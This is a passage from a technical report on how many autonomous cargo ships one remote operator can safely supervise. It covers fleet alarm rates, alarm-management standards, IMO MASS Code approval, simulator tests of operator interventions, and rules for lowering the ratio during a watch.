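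Fowler and Gustafson, in *Video game play as a fatigue countermeasure in air traffic controllers*, found that playing a video game made controllers more alert for at least 30 minutes afterwards, so a game during a break might be worth trying. But they measured alertness, mainly with eye measurements, and an alert operator can still look in the wrong place. Half an hour is a small part of a watch, and a game at the desk would distract the operator from the ships.

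### Calling operators only when needed

If people are bad at watching reliable machines, a company could stop asking them to do it. In Porathe's concept, operators may be idle for a long time until an alarm calls them to the desk. In Hansa, he argues that designers should always assume the ROC could be unmanned, so that the ship has a safe course of action if nobody answers.

This would spare operators the worst of the boredom, but they would start each incident knowing little about the ship. It would also remove the person who might notice dangers the automation has missed. If each ship meets one such danger every 10,000 hours, the illustrative rate used earlier, a fleet of thirty would meet one about every two weeks with nobody watching. Even a bored operator who noticed only half of them would prevent many accidents.

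A company could reduce that risk by calling operators for short, scheduled checks as well as for alarms. But checks far enough apart to give operators a real break would come too late for most close encounters. Somebody therefore still has to keep watch near other traffic, and on-call supervision makes sense only where the automation rarely misses a danger or there is plenty of time to respond, as with a slow engine fault in mid-ocean.

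## Alarms from a whole fleet

Calling operators to the desk only when an alarm sounds can work if alarms are rare and usually matter, but today's ships often have frequent alarms, many of which don't matter. Schliemann-Haug, Hemmingsen and Kloch (2025), in *Alarm Management in the Maritime Industry*, asked officers on 15 ships about their ten most typical alarms. Bridge officers said about a quarter of these required action, and engineers said about a third. A remote operator supervising several ships could get all their alarms, including the useless ones.

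### One fault, many alarms

Most alarms monitor a single measurement, and the makers of each system choose its alarms with little regard for the rest of the ship. One fault can therefore set off many accurate alarms. If a generator stops, there are alarms for low voltage at the switchboard, for the stopped pumps that it was powering, and for pressures and temperatures that go out of range wherever those pumps were needed. The 2019 blackout on *Viking Sky* set off about 1,000 alarms within ten seconds.

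A single fault can also set off the same alarm repeatedly, for example when a reading hovers around its limit. On one cruise ship, the spa pool plant and a water-dosing system produced about 149,000 alarms in a year. Badly adjusted sensors can cause repeated alarms on cargo ships too. If six sister ships share the same bad setting, their operator gets the same nuisance alarm from all six.

### Totals for one, three and six ships

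There seem to be no published alarm rates from a ROC that supervises several cargo ships, so the best available figures come from conventional ships. In *Alarm Management in the Maritime Industry*, Schliemann-Haug (2024) counted bridge alarms on two cruise ships of the same design. Observers spent almost 16 hours on each bridge and wrote down the alarms by hand, because some systems weren't connected to a common log. *How the maritime industry can address alarm fatigue* (2025), a later report from the same research at the classification society Lloyd's Register, gives an average of 105 engine-room alarms an hour on one large cruise ship. Schliemann-Haug noted only three engine-room alarms during an eight-hour visit to a chemical tanker.

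| Alarms per hour | 1 ship | 3 ships | 6 ships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge, open sea | 9.5 | 29 | 57 |
| Bridge, coastal waters | 18 | 55 | 110 |
| Bridge, confined waters | 28 | 84 | 167 |
| Engine room, cruise ship | 105 | 315 | 630 |
| Engine room, chemical tanker | 0.4 | 1.1 | 2.3 |

The totals for three and six ships come from multiplying the figures for one ship, and they assume that the ROC forwards every alarm. That assumption is probably too pessimistic, since an autonomous ship doesn't need a person to acknowledge that it is approaching a waypoint. The type of ship also matters more than the number. Six tankers like the one in the table would send their operator far fewer engine alarms than a single cruise ship.

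Equipment settings may also affect how often alarms sound. In the open sea, one of the sister ships had 14.7 bridge alarms an hour and the other had 4.3. The first used the company's settings for its chart display and radar, while the captain of the second had chosen more relaxed ones. Differences in traffic and ports may also have contributed.

Operators can't reliably say how many alarms they get. The engineers with 105 alarms an hour had guessed 22. Officers who passed through the Strait of Gibraltar at night estimated 50–70 alarms when there had been 163. A company should therefore count the alarms before it adds a ship.

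### What control-room standards allow

Process plants had this problem first. During a 1994 accident at the Milford Haven refinery in Wales, alarms went off every two or three seconds for hours and hindered the operators. Research for Britain's safety regulator followed, and in 1999 an association of equipment users published a guide, EEMUA 191. The American standard ISA 18.2, published in 2009, drew on the guide, and both influenced the international standard IEC 62682, first published in 2014.

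EEMUA 191 requires every alarm to have a purpose, a defined response and enough time for the operator to carry it out. Schliemann-Haug assessed ships using figures from the 2014 edition of IEC 62682, which treats about six alarms an hour as very likely to be acceptable and about 12 as the most an operator can manage. Both figures are averages over at least 30 days for each operator's console, so the limit doesn't rise when a company connects another ship to the same console.

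With six ships, each can therefore send only two alarms an hour before the operator reaches the maximum. Open-sea alarms on the cruise ships' bridges would have to fall by almost 80% to meet that limit. Passing on only the quarter that require action would still leave about 15 an hour from six ships. This figure is rough because it relies on officers' descriptions of typical alarms rather than a count.

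An alarm flood, in the standard's definition, begins with a ten-minute period containing more than ten alarms and ends with one containing fewer than five. If alarms arrive at random at the open-sea rate, $n$ ships send an average of $\lambda = 9.5n/6$ in ten minutes, and the chance that a given period starts a flood is

$$P(N > 10) = 1 - \sum_{k=0}^{10} \frac{e^{-\lambda}\lambda^k}{k!}.$$

This is about 1% with three ships but 35% with six. With six, a flood would last about four hours on average, because periods with fewer than five alarms would be rare. The operator would be in a flood about 2% of the time with three ships and 90% with six, compared with a target of 1%. Real alarms come in bursts, so these percentages are only illustrative, but they show how doubling the number of ships could far more than double the time spent in floods.

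EEMUA 191 also gives a simple formula for the workload that alarms create,

$$W = R \times T,$$

where $R$ is the rate of alarms and $T$ is the average time needed to respond to one. At 30 seconds each, the figure in the guide's own example, alarms from six ships would take up 48% of the operator's time in the open sea and 92% in coastal waters. In confined waters they would need 84 minutes in every hour.

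Schliemann-Haug questions whether alarm limits from process plants suit ships, because bridge officers must respond to alarms while manoeuvring. If the limits don't suit ships, 12 alarms an hour may be too many for a bridge officer. A remote operator who is only supervising works more like a plant operator, until one of the ships needs steering.

A fleet can also miss a target that each of its ships meets. One ship that carries trucks and trailers was in an alarm flood only 0.42% of the time, well within the 1% target, though its worst ten minutes brought 282 alarms. If six such ships had floods independently, at least one would be in a flood 2.5% of the time. Schliemann-Haug and colleagues examined five ships whose engine rooms are designed to run unattended, probably the closest match to an uncrewed ship. On the best of them, no alarm sounded on 70% of nights. If six ships like that one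 had alarms independently, the whole fleet would have no alarms on only about 12% of nights.

### Which ship comes first?

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, divides alerts into four priorities in its 2009 Code on Alerts and Indicators:

- An *emergency alarm* means immediate danger to people or the ship, and requires immediate action.
- An *alarm* requires immediate attention and action to keep the ship operating safely.
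- A *warning* requires no immediate action, but the situation may become hazardous if nobody acts.
- A *caution* requires more attention than usual but doesn't justify a warning.

These priorities rank alerts within a single ship. Suppose ship A loses its engine in mid-ocean and raises an alarm, while ship B raises a warning because another vessel is slowly closing on it. Each label may be right for its own ship. But a combined list puts A's alarm first, even though A could drift safely for a day and B has only 15 minutes. If both ships raise alarms, the code doesn't rank one above the other. MUNIN's coloured flags have the same limitation, since two red flags look equally urgent.

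A warning is also riskier when the operator supervises several ships. An officer on a bridge can deal with it a few minutes later, but a remote operator may spend those minutes on another ship while the problem becomes an emergency.

European rules for large aircraft go further than the IMO's code. Under these rules, designers must rank alerts within the warning and caution categories, and an alert may need a higher category in some phases of flight. A ROC would need to rank alerts across its fleet in a similar way, taking account of each ship's position, traffic and weather. Using different words or colours would not be enough, because none of the officers Schliemann-Haug's team interviewed distinguished between alarms and warnings, even after hearing the official definitions.

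### Reducing the alarms without hiding the fault

The safest first step is to fix the causes of the alarms. On the 11 ships whose engine-room logs Schliemann-Haug and colleagues analysed, the ten most frequent alarms made up 39% of the total on average. On one cruise ship, a researcher and the crew dealt with six of the top ten in a week. Those six had produced about 21% of the ship's alarms over six months, and the owner's later repairs addressed another 27%. Two of the alarms came from incorrectly fitted valves. Changing the alarm limits would have stopped those alarms without correcting the valves. Halving the open-sea total for six ships would bring it down to 28 alarms an hour, which is about what three ships send now but still more than twice the maximum in IEC 62682.

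Grouping replaces several related alarms with one, such as "cooling system fault". Under the IMO's standard for bridge alerts, one situation should raise no more than one alert where practicable. But engineers complained that grouped alarms didn't tell them what was wrong, so they had to find a local panel elsewhere on the ship. Nobody can do that on an uncrewed ship, so the operator needs the details on the screen. Grouping can also hide a new fault. If "cooling system fault" is already showing because of a faulty sensor, a real leak may not trigger another sound.

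Suppression hides alarms that the operator doesn't need. IOGP's *Lessons in alarm management for well operations* (2024), from the oil and gas producers' association, lists several types. Event-based suppression could hide the low-pressure alarms that normally follow a blackout, but it might also hide the alarm for a real oil leak in the generator the operator is trying to restart. Time-delay filtering removes alarms that clear quickly. On *Viking Sky*, a ten-second filter would probably have removed most or all of the 18 brief low-oil alarms that came hours before the blackout. A safer filter would mute the repeated alarms but show the operator that the same one had returned 18 times.

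Hiding expected alarms can help only if the system also reports any that are missing. Schliemann-Haug and colleagues point out that when safety shutdowns work correctly, they set off so many alarms that it is very hard to see which shutdown failed to act. If nine of ten pumps stop as expected, a good display would hide those nine and show the one that kept running.

When a system doesn't filter alarms well, people do it themselves. Lloyd's Register found that during one cruise ship's departure, the watchkeeper silenced 34 of the 42 alarms that observers noted. The log recorded 106 alarms. On that system, an alarm that someone has silenced but not acknowledged doesn't sound again when the problem returns. In a ROC, the next operator could take over a ship without knowing that one of its alarms was effectively switched off.

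Ranking alarms by time to danger would put ship B before ship A in the earlier example, if the automation estimates the times correctly. But slow problems can keep dropping down the list. With 57 alarms an hour, a small oil leak might not reach the top until it had become urgent, so the list should also show how long each alarm has been waiting.

Some alarms come too late for ranking to help. Specialists in process plants often design alarms to give the operator ten minutes to respond, and rarely accept less than five. Ships should probably follow the same rule and act automatically when there is less time, especially if the operator may be busy with another ship.

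Escalation sends an unanswered alarm to a colleague, who has less time left and knows less about the ship. It can also overload that colleague with alarms. MUNIN planned one supervisor for 30 ships. At the open-sea rate, those ships would send 285 alarms an hour. If operators left only 5% unanswered, the supervisor would get 14 an hour, which is more than the maximum. A company should therefore reserve escalation for alarms with a short deadline.

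### Choosing what the operator sees

Porathe's alarm screen explains an alert instead of adding it to a long list. In his example, an orange border marks the alert as a warning, and an icon shows a ship on the port bow as it would look from the bridge. Red pie charts count down to the automation's planned turn to starboard. The screen also gives the weather, the collision rule that applies and other courses the operator can select with a click. For *Viking Sky*, it might have offered "defer engine shutdown" while still showing the oil pressure.

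This is a concept, not a tested system, and Porathe acknowledges that it requires the automation to interpret the situation correctly, which won't always be possible. A confident explanation of the wrong fault could mislead an operator more than a list would, so the raw readings should remain easy to access. The example also covers only one ship, so a centre would still need a way to choose between two screens that open at the same time.

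Porathe's main rule for handovers is that the automation must never pass a ship to an unprepared operator. His operator readiness levels could let a ship raise alarms earlier when its operator is busy, but more of those alarms would be unnecessary because some situations resolve on their own.

*The Remote Support Centre* (Klang, Lindkvist and colleagues, 2025) describes how a Swedish project tried to decide which signals to send ashore. The project connected three crewed ferries, *Tellus*, *Kostervåg* and *Clara*, to a centre in Stockholm. The ferries could transmit thousands of technical signals, so the researchers and ferry companies developed seven scenarios based on skippers' experiences and asked which signals would have helped. Unusual rudder angles, for example, could show that a skipper was struggling in heavy rain. The system would notify the operator only when a value crossed a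 preset limit or behaved irregularly.

In another scenario, a sudden change in an engine's air temperature leads the operator to check the cooling water and discover an electrical fault. The water temperature is useful only after the air temperature changes, so a signal can be worth keeping even if it should never trigger an alarm. Choosing signals from remembered incidents may also leave out those that would reveal a fault nobody has experienced.

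Sorting the signals was still "a huge task" after the researchers visited *Tellus* in 2023. In live tests the following summer, staff ashore found it useful to check generators, alarms and battery charging, and to contact the crews daily. Klang and colleagues suggest that one person could monitor several vessels if the system reported only deviations. They didn't test this systematically, and all three ferries had crews who could notice anything missed ashore.

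### When an expected alert is missing

Removing an alert may not reduce the operator's work. Bogg and Birrell (2026), in *Do Not Adjust Your Set!*, asked 24 people to monitor videos from three, five, seven and nine automated road vehicles, for 15 minutes each, and decide when a stopped vehicle needed help from another operator. Each video had a coloured border, a timer and a message explaining why the vehicle had stopped. The border normally turned amber after ten seconds, but once in each session it stayed green throughout a much longer stop.

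Without the amber alert, people intervened more often, both when the vehicle needed help ($p = 0.004$) and when it didn't ($p = 0.002$). Bogg and Birrell had expected them to miss more problems. The researchers think a stationary vehicle makes people want to act, while the alert reassures them that the vehicle has detected that it has stopped. People were also more likely to intervene the longer a vehicle stood still.

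Another possible explanation for the result is that participants thought a green border around a stationary vehicle was a malfunction, because they had learned that green meant the vehicle was moving. Each participant also encountered only two missing alerts of each kind, always in a vehicle's last event of the session, when they may already have been more willing to step in.

Either explanation is a reason to be careful with suppression in a ROC. If a ship slows down and the expected message doesn't appear, an operator with six ships may spend several minutes checking that ship, or take control unnecessarily. A quiet note such as "slowing for traffic, no action needed" could prevent that. But in the experiment the amber alert also made people less likely to intervene when the vehicle needed help, so a ship should send such a note only when there is good reason to trust its automation's assessment.

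## How a ratio is tested and approved

A company that wants one operator to supervise four ships has to convince each ship's flag state, the country that registers the ship and enforces safety rules on it. The new international code for autonomous ships doesn't specify how many ships one operator may supervise, so the company has to propose a ratio and supply the evidence for it.

### What the rules require

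IMO (2026) announced the adoption of its *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* on 21 May 2026, as scheduled. The code applies to cargo ships under SOLAS, the main convention on safety at sea. It is voluntary for now, and IMO invited governments to give effect to it from 1 July. According to the *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session*, IMO aims to adopt a binding version in 2030 and bring it into force in 2032, although several delegations thought this unrealistic and suggested 2036.

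The code sets no maximum number of ships for an operator, a master or a centre. A centre with several ships needs a separate manning document for each ship, plus a joint plan for watchkeeping and other tasks. Every flag state that issued one of the manning documents has to approve the joint plan. If six ships fly three flags, the most cautious of the three governments may in effect decide the ratio. Adding a ship can also reopen the approval. In the code's example, adding a second ship to a centre approved for one may require a review of the original assumptions.

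Under the code, remote operators should always be able and prepared to take over from the automation. The more workable reading is that somebody in the centre must be ready for each ship. A strict reading would rule out almost any ratio above one, because an operator who is steering one ship isn't ready to take over another. When an emergency alarm sounds, dedicated operators and the ship's master should be able to take control until the emergency is over, so somebody else has to look after their other ships.

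The master could become a bottleneck before the operators do. Each ship has exactly one master at any time, who may be ashore, but the code doesn't limit how many ships one master can have. MUNIN planned one captain for 30 ships. Under the code, the master should check and approve any change to a voyage plan before the automation uses it. If each of 30 ships changes its plan twice a day, the master gets a request every 24 minutes on average, day and night.

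Another provision requires the master to be aboard whenever anyone else is, which makes gradual change harder. A company can't put a master ashore in command while a safety crew stays on the ship. Until the last crew member leaves, the person ashore can only rehearse the role.

Norway assesses autonomous ships case by case, according to risk. The Norwegian Maritime Authority's *Føringer i forbindelse med bygging eller installering av automatisert funksjonalitet* (2020), a circular on ships built to sail wholly or partly without a crew, describes the documents an applicant has to supply and the principles for assessing them. The circular was valid for five years at most, so it should have lapsed at the end of 2025 unless the authority extended or replaced it. The case-by-case approach leaves the applicant to justify a ratio, and Massterly's step-by-step approvals are consistent with this.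 The British provisions described earlier, on overlapping watches and calling in specialists, concern how a watch runs and don't limit how many ships it covers.

Work at EMSA and DNV has concentrated on what operators need to know. In a study for EMSA, Jung and colleagues propose a 15-week course and 15 weeks of in-service training for people who already hold a watch officer's certificate. Senior operators would take a further 15-week course and eight weeks in service. These are proposals for regulators to discuss. DNV's *Supporting remote control operations in shipping* announced a competence standard for operators and a supporting recommended practice, developed with Kongsberg Maritime, Wilhelmsen, the University of South-Eastern Norway and the Norwegian Maritime Authority. Better training may well let an operator manage more ships, but a certificate of competence doesn't show how many.

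### Listing and timing the work

IMO's code divides approval into five steps: preliminary design, approval of that design, testing, final approval and operation. To justify a ratio, a company could list the operator's tasks, estimate how long each takes, simulate the watch and then test real operators. The flag state could approve the ratio with limits and revise it as the company records near misses.

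The task list should cover each phase of the voyage separately. The record that accompanies a ship's certificate already has a table showing who or what performs each function in each phase, and who supervises it. The code also calls for enough detail to evaluate the operators' expected workload.

For each task, the company then estimates how often it arises and how long it takes. Suppose that the estimates for one ship in coastal waters, over an eight-hour watch, are as follows (the figures are invented):

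| Task | How often | Time each | Average per watch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine check | 8 per watch | 4 min | 32 min |
| Change to the voyage plan | 1 per watch | 10 min | 10 min |
| Radio call | 4 per watch | 2 min | 8 min |
| Engine fault | 1 in 10 watches | 30 min | 3 min |
| Close encounter | 1 in 5 watches | 15 min | 3 min |
| Total | | | 56 min |

Four ships would keep the operator busy for 47% of the watch, six for 70% and eight for 93%. With eight ships, the two rare tasks take only six of the 56 busy minutes in each hour, but they are the most likely to end in an accident, so the company needs to know how often they coincide.

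A desk supervising four ships around the clock would have about 880 close encounters a year. For any one ship, at least one of the other three would have an engine fault or a close encounter for an average of 18 minutes per watch. About 3.8% of encounters, or 33 a year, would therefore begin while the operator was busy with a serious problem on another ship. Increasing the number of ships by half, to six, would raise this to about 82 a year, two and a half times as many.

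A computer simulation can run thousands of such watches and include things this calculation leaves out, such as storms, lost data links and handovers. The company should also run the simulation with less favourable estimates. If faults and encounters are both twice as frequent, they will coincide four times as often.

Simulated operators behave as the programmer assumes, so the next step is to test real people with the proposed number of ships and with a larger number. If operators do as well with six ships as with four, a centre approved for four has some margin for days when an operator is ill. If they do much worse with six, four may already be close to the limit. Under the code, simulation can be part of the evidence but cannot replace full-scale tests. For tests at sea, a flag state can issue provisional certificates for a set period and area, and the company should add safeguards, such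 as a crew on board.

### Intervening if and only if necessary

A good test also needs a way to score supervision. In 2024, Norwegian researchers published a simulator method based on the standard that the operator should intervene if, and only if, necessary.

In the experiment, seven second-year deck officers each took part in eight scenarios in random order, for a total of 56 runs. The researchers chose the scenarios from 1,010 real ferry crossings of Storfjorden in Norway, in waters three to four nautical miles wide. The officers supervised an 80-metre container ship from a simulated bridge. At the start of each run, the system alerted the officer to a possible conflict and showed the ship's planned manoeuvre on a chart. The officer then had one to two minutes to assess the traffic before the ship carried out the plan.

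The researchers wrote all the plans in advance, some good and others dangerous or poor, so that every officer faced the same decision. Independent experts judged whether each scenario required an intervention, and the method excludes any scenario on which they disagree.

Each run has one of four results. The operator can intervene in time when necessary ($TP$), fail to do so ($FN$), leave the ship alone when no intervention is necessary ($TN$), or intervene anyway ($FP$). The scores are

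$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}, \qquad \text{specificity} = \frac{TN}{TN+FP}.$$

Accuracy is the share of all runs in which the operator made the right choice. Sensitivity and specificity are both needed too, because an operator who takes over every time has perfect sensitivity but zero specificity.

One officer intervened in seven of the eight scenarios and another in only two. The published totals imply that four scenarios required intervention and four did not. The first officer caught all four dangerous plans but overrode three of the four good ones, for a specificity of 25%. The second missed at least two of the dangerous plans. An approval based on the average of these two officers would not reflect how either of them performed.

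Results also depended heavily on the traffic. All seven officers correctly intervened in one scenario, but five intervened unnecessarily in another, where a ferry gave way although the collision rules required it to hold its course. Two of those five brought their ship dangerously close to another vessel without realising it, and told interviewers afterwards that they had understood the situation and acted properly.

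Officers who felt they understood the system's reasoning were no more accurate than the others. A flag state should therefore not rely on operators' assurances that they can follow what four ships are doing. The researchers concluded that user tests may help with approval but are not sufficient.

Some unnecessary interventions were less worrying than the scores suggest, because several officers took over only to carry out a plan they agreed with sooner. A button to approve the manoeuvre immediately would have let them do this without taking manual control, which could save a lot of time in a ROC.

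### What to add for several ships

The officers in this experiment supervised one ship, but they came to each situation cold, as an operator with several ships often would. That makes the method a good starting point for testing a ratio. It would need these additions:

- *A task in progress.* The notification should arrive while the operator is working on another ship, and the clock should start when it arrives, not when the operator turns to it.
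- *Overlapping decisions.* Two ships should sometimes need a decision at once. An operator who is right 90% of the time on each ship, independently, gets both right only 81% of the time.
- *The other ships.* An intervention that saves one ship shouldn't count as a full success if the operator misses a deadline on another.
- *Mistakes between ships.* The test should record commands to the wrong ship and ships left under manual control by accident.
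- *Missed dangers.* The system always notified the officers in 2024. Some test scenarios should have no notification, so that the operator has to notice the danger.
- *Quiet periods.* Some events should come hours into an uneventful watch.

The automation in the experiment was also wrong more often than an acceptable system would be, with half the scenarios needing an intervention. Suppose that one plan in 100 is dangerous, and that operators stop 90% of dangerous plans (sensitivity) and accept 75% of good ones (specificity). In 1,000 notifications, they would stop nine of the ten dangerous plans and override about 248 good ones. Most of those interventions would waste only a little time with one ship, but with four, each would take the operator away from the other three. Specificity should therefore carry more weight in approving a higher ratio.

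### What 100 successful trials prove

Suppose that operators with four ships face 100 staged emergencies and handle every one in time. By the formula applied earlier to MUNIN's trials, the highest failure rate still compatible with this result, at 95% confidence, is

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/100} \approx 3\%.$$

In other words, a centre whose operators fail in three of every 100 emergencies would still get a perfect score about one time in 20. A single failure in the 100 trials would raise the limit to 4.7%. The limit falls slowly as the number of trials grows:

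| Trials without a failure | Failure rate still possible |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Whether a 3% failure rate is acceptable depends on how often the emergency occurs. In the coastal example, 33 encounters a year began while the operator was busy with another serious problem. At 3%, each desk would have about one failure a year. Suppose instead that each ship loses all power near the shore once in 20 years. A desk supervising four ships would have one blackout every five years, and at the same failure rate its operator would mishandle one about every 170 years.

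A hundred trials are more reassuring for rare emergencies than for common ones if operators respond as well at work as they do in the simulator. They may do much worse, because people in a simulator trial know that something is about to go wrong, while an operator at work may not have seen a blackout for five years. If each desk has one blackout every five years, a centre with five desks would need a century to collect 100 real ones, so experience at sea can't correct the estimate soon enough. The trials also cover only the emergencies that somebody thought to stage.

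As with MUNIN's trials, the result is too optimistic if the same people repeat the test. If ten operators do ten trials each, and results from the same person have a correlation of 0.1, the 100 trials provide only as much information as about 53 independent ones, and the limit rises from 3% to 5.5%. Because the seven officers differed so much in 2024, a company should test as many operators as it can.

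IMO's code calls for the level of safety expected of a conventional ship, which is even harder to prove. If a conventional bridge team and a remote operator both failed in 5% of staged emergencies, researchers would need about 1,470 trials of each to have an 80% chance of showing that the operator is no more than two percentage points worse. No company is likely to run that many trials for every ratio. Flag states will have to approve ratios on weaker evidence, which is a good reason to attach limits to the approvals.

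### Limits, near misses and revisions

An approval for "four ships per operator" should also state the waters, the minimum visibility and the amount of traffic it covers, since these affect the work as much as the number of ships does. The code's template for describing a ship's operations suggests one way to limit traffic, which is to cap the number of vessels within six nautical miles. The approval should also specify the displays and software that the operators used in the tests, the length of the watch and how many colleagues must be available to help. The flag state could write all this in the record that accompanies a centre's certificate, which has a section for operational limits, including human ones.

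Once ships are in service, missed deadlines should be too rare to show whether a ratio is working. Near misses are more useful because they are more common. Suppose a centre handles 2,000 requests a year, misses two deadlines, and has 40 near misses, in which the operator meets the deadline but uses more than three quarters of the available time. If the danger doubled, the centre would expect four missed deadlines and 80 near misses. Four missed deadlines could easily be chance, since a centre that averages two a year would have four or more about one year in seven. A rise from 40 near misses to 80 would almost certainly reflect a real increase in danger.

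The company should also record unnecessary interventions, commands sent to the wrong ship and every request by an operator for relief. IMO's code calls for data storage of at least 30 days, which is too short to show a trend over a year. In December 2026, an IMO working group is due to design a template for countries to report their experience with the code. If the template includes the number of ships per operator and the response time for each request, companies could learn from one another's near misses. Japan could contribute early data from its MEGURI 2040 project, which is running trials with four vessels and two remote centres.

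The flag state and the company should agree in advance what would change the ratio. For example, they could agree that after two missed deadlines in six months, the centre returns to three ships per operator until it has found the cause. Without such a rule, a company that has already cut its staff will be tempted to explain away each near miss. New software should also prompt a review, even if the number of ships stays the same.

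### Lowering the ratio during a watch

An approved ratio is a maximum for good conditions. The centre's procedures should list the events that lower it, so that a busy operator doesn't have to argue the point:

| Event | What should happen |
|---|---|
| Fog, dense traffic or difficult waters | The operator keeps only as many ships as the approval allows in those conditions |
| Remote control or an emergency on one ship | A colleague takes all the operator's other ships |
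| A ship loses backup equipment or enters a fallback state | The centre treats it as a ship in difficult waters |
| Requests are waiting and one may miss its deadline | A colleague takes the next request or some of the ships |
| The operator is ill or too tired | A relief operator takes the whole group |
| The relief operator is unavailable | Every operator returns to a lower limit |
| One cause affects several ships | The centre calls in reserves and divides the affected ships |

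The equipment can support some of these changes. Under IMO's code, a workstation that receives alerts from several ships should sort them by ship and be able to pass a ship's alerts to another workstation. An abnormal situation involving more than one ship should count as an alarm, which would give the centre a clear signal to call for help.

The code doesn't specify who can lower the ratio. It makes the master responsible for the ship at all times and upholds the master's overriding authority, so a master should be able to demand a dedicated operator. If two masters want the same relief operator at once, a supervisor who can see the whole fleet should decide which ship gets the operator, while each master remains free to slow or stop their own ship.

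Operators also need the authority to give up a ship without asking permission, because they may be the first to notice that they are falling behind. They should remain responsible for the ship until a colleague accepts it. Raising the ratio again is less urgent, so both the operator and the supervisor should have to agree to it. Managers responsible for costs or schedules should have no say in either decision during a watch.

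This works only if another operator has room for the extra ships. Suppose five operators have four ships each, and fog lowers the limit to two ships for two of them. Four ships then need a new operator, and one relief operator can take them all. If fog reaches a third operator's ships, two more need a new operator and none is available. The supervisor would then have to call in another person or keep those ships out of the fog until someone is free.
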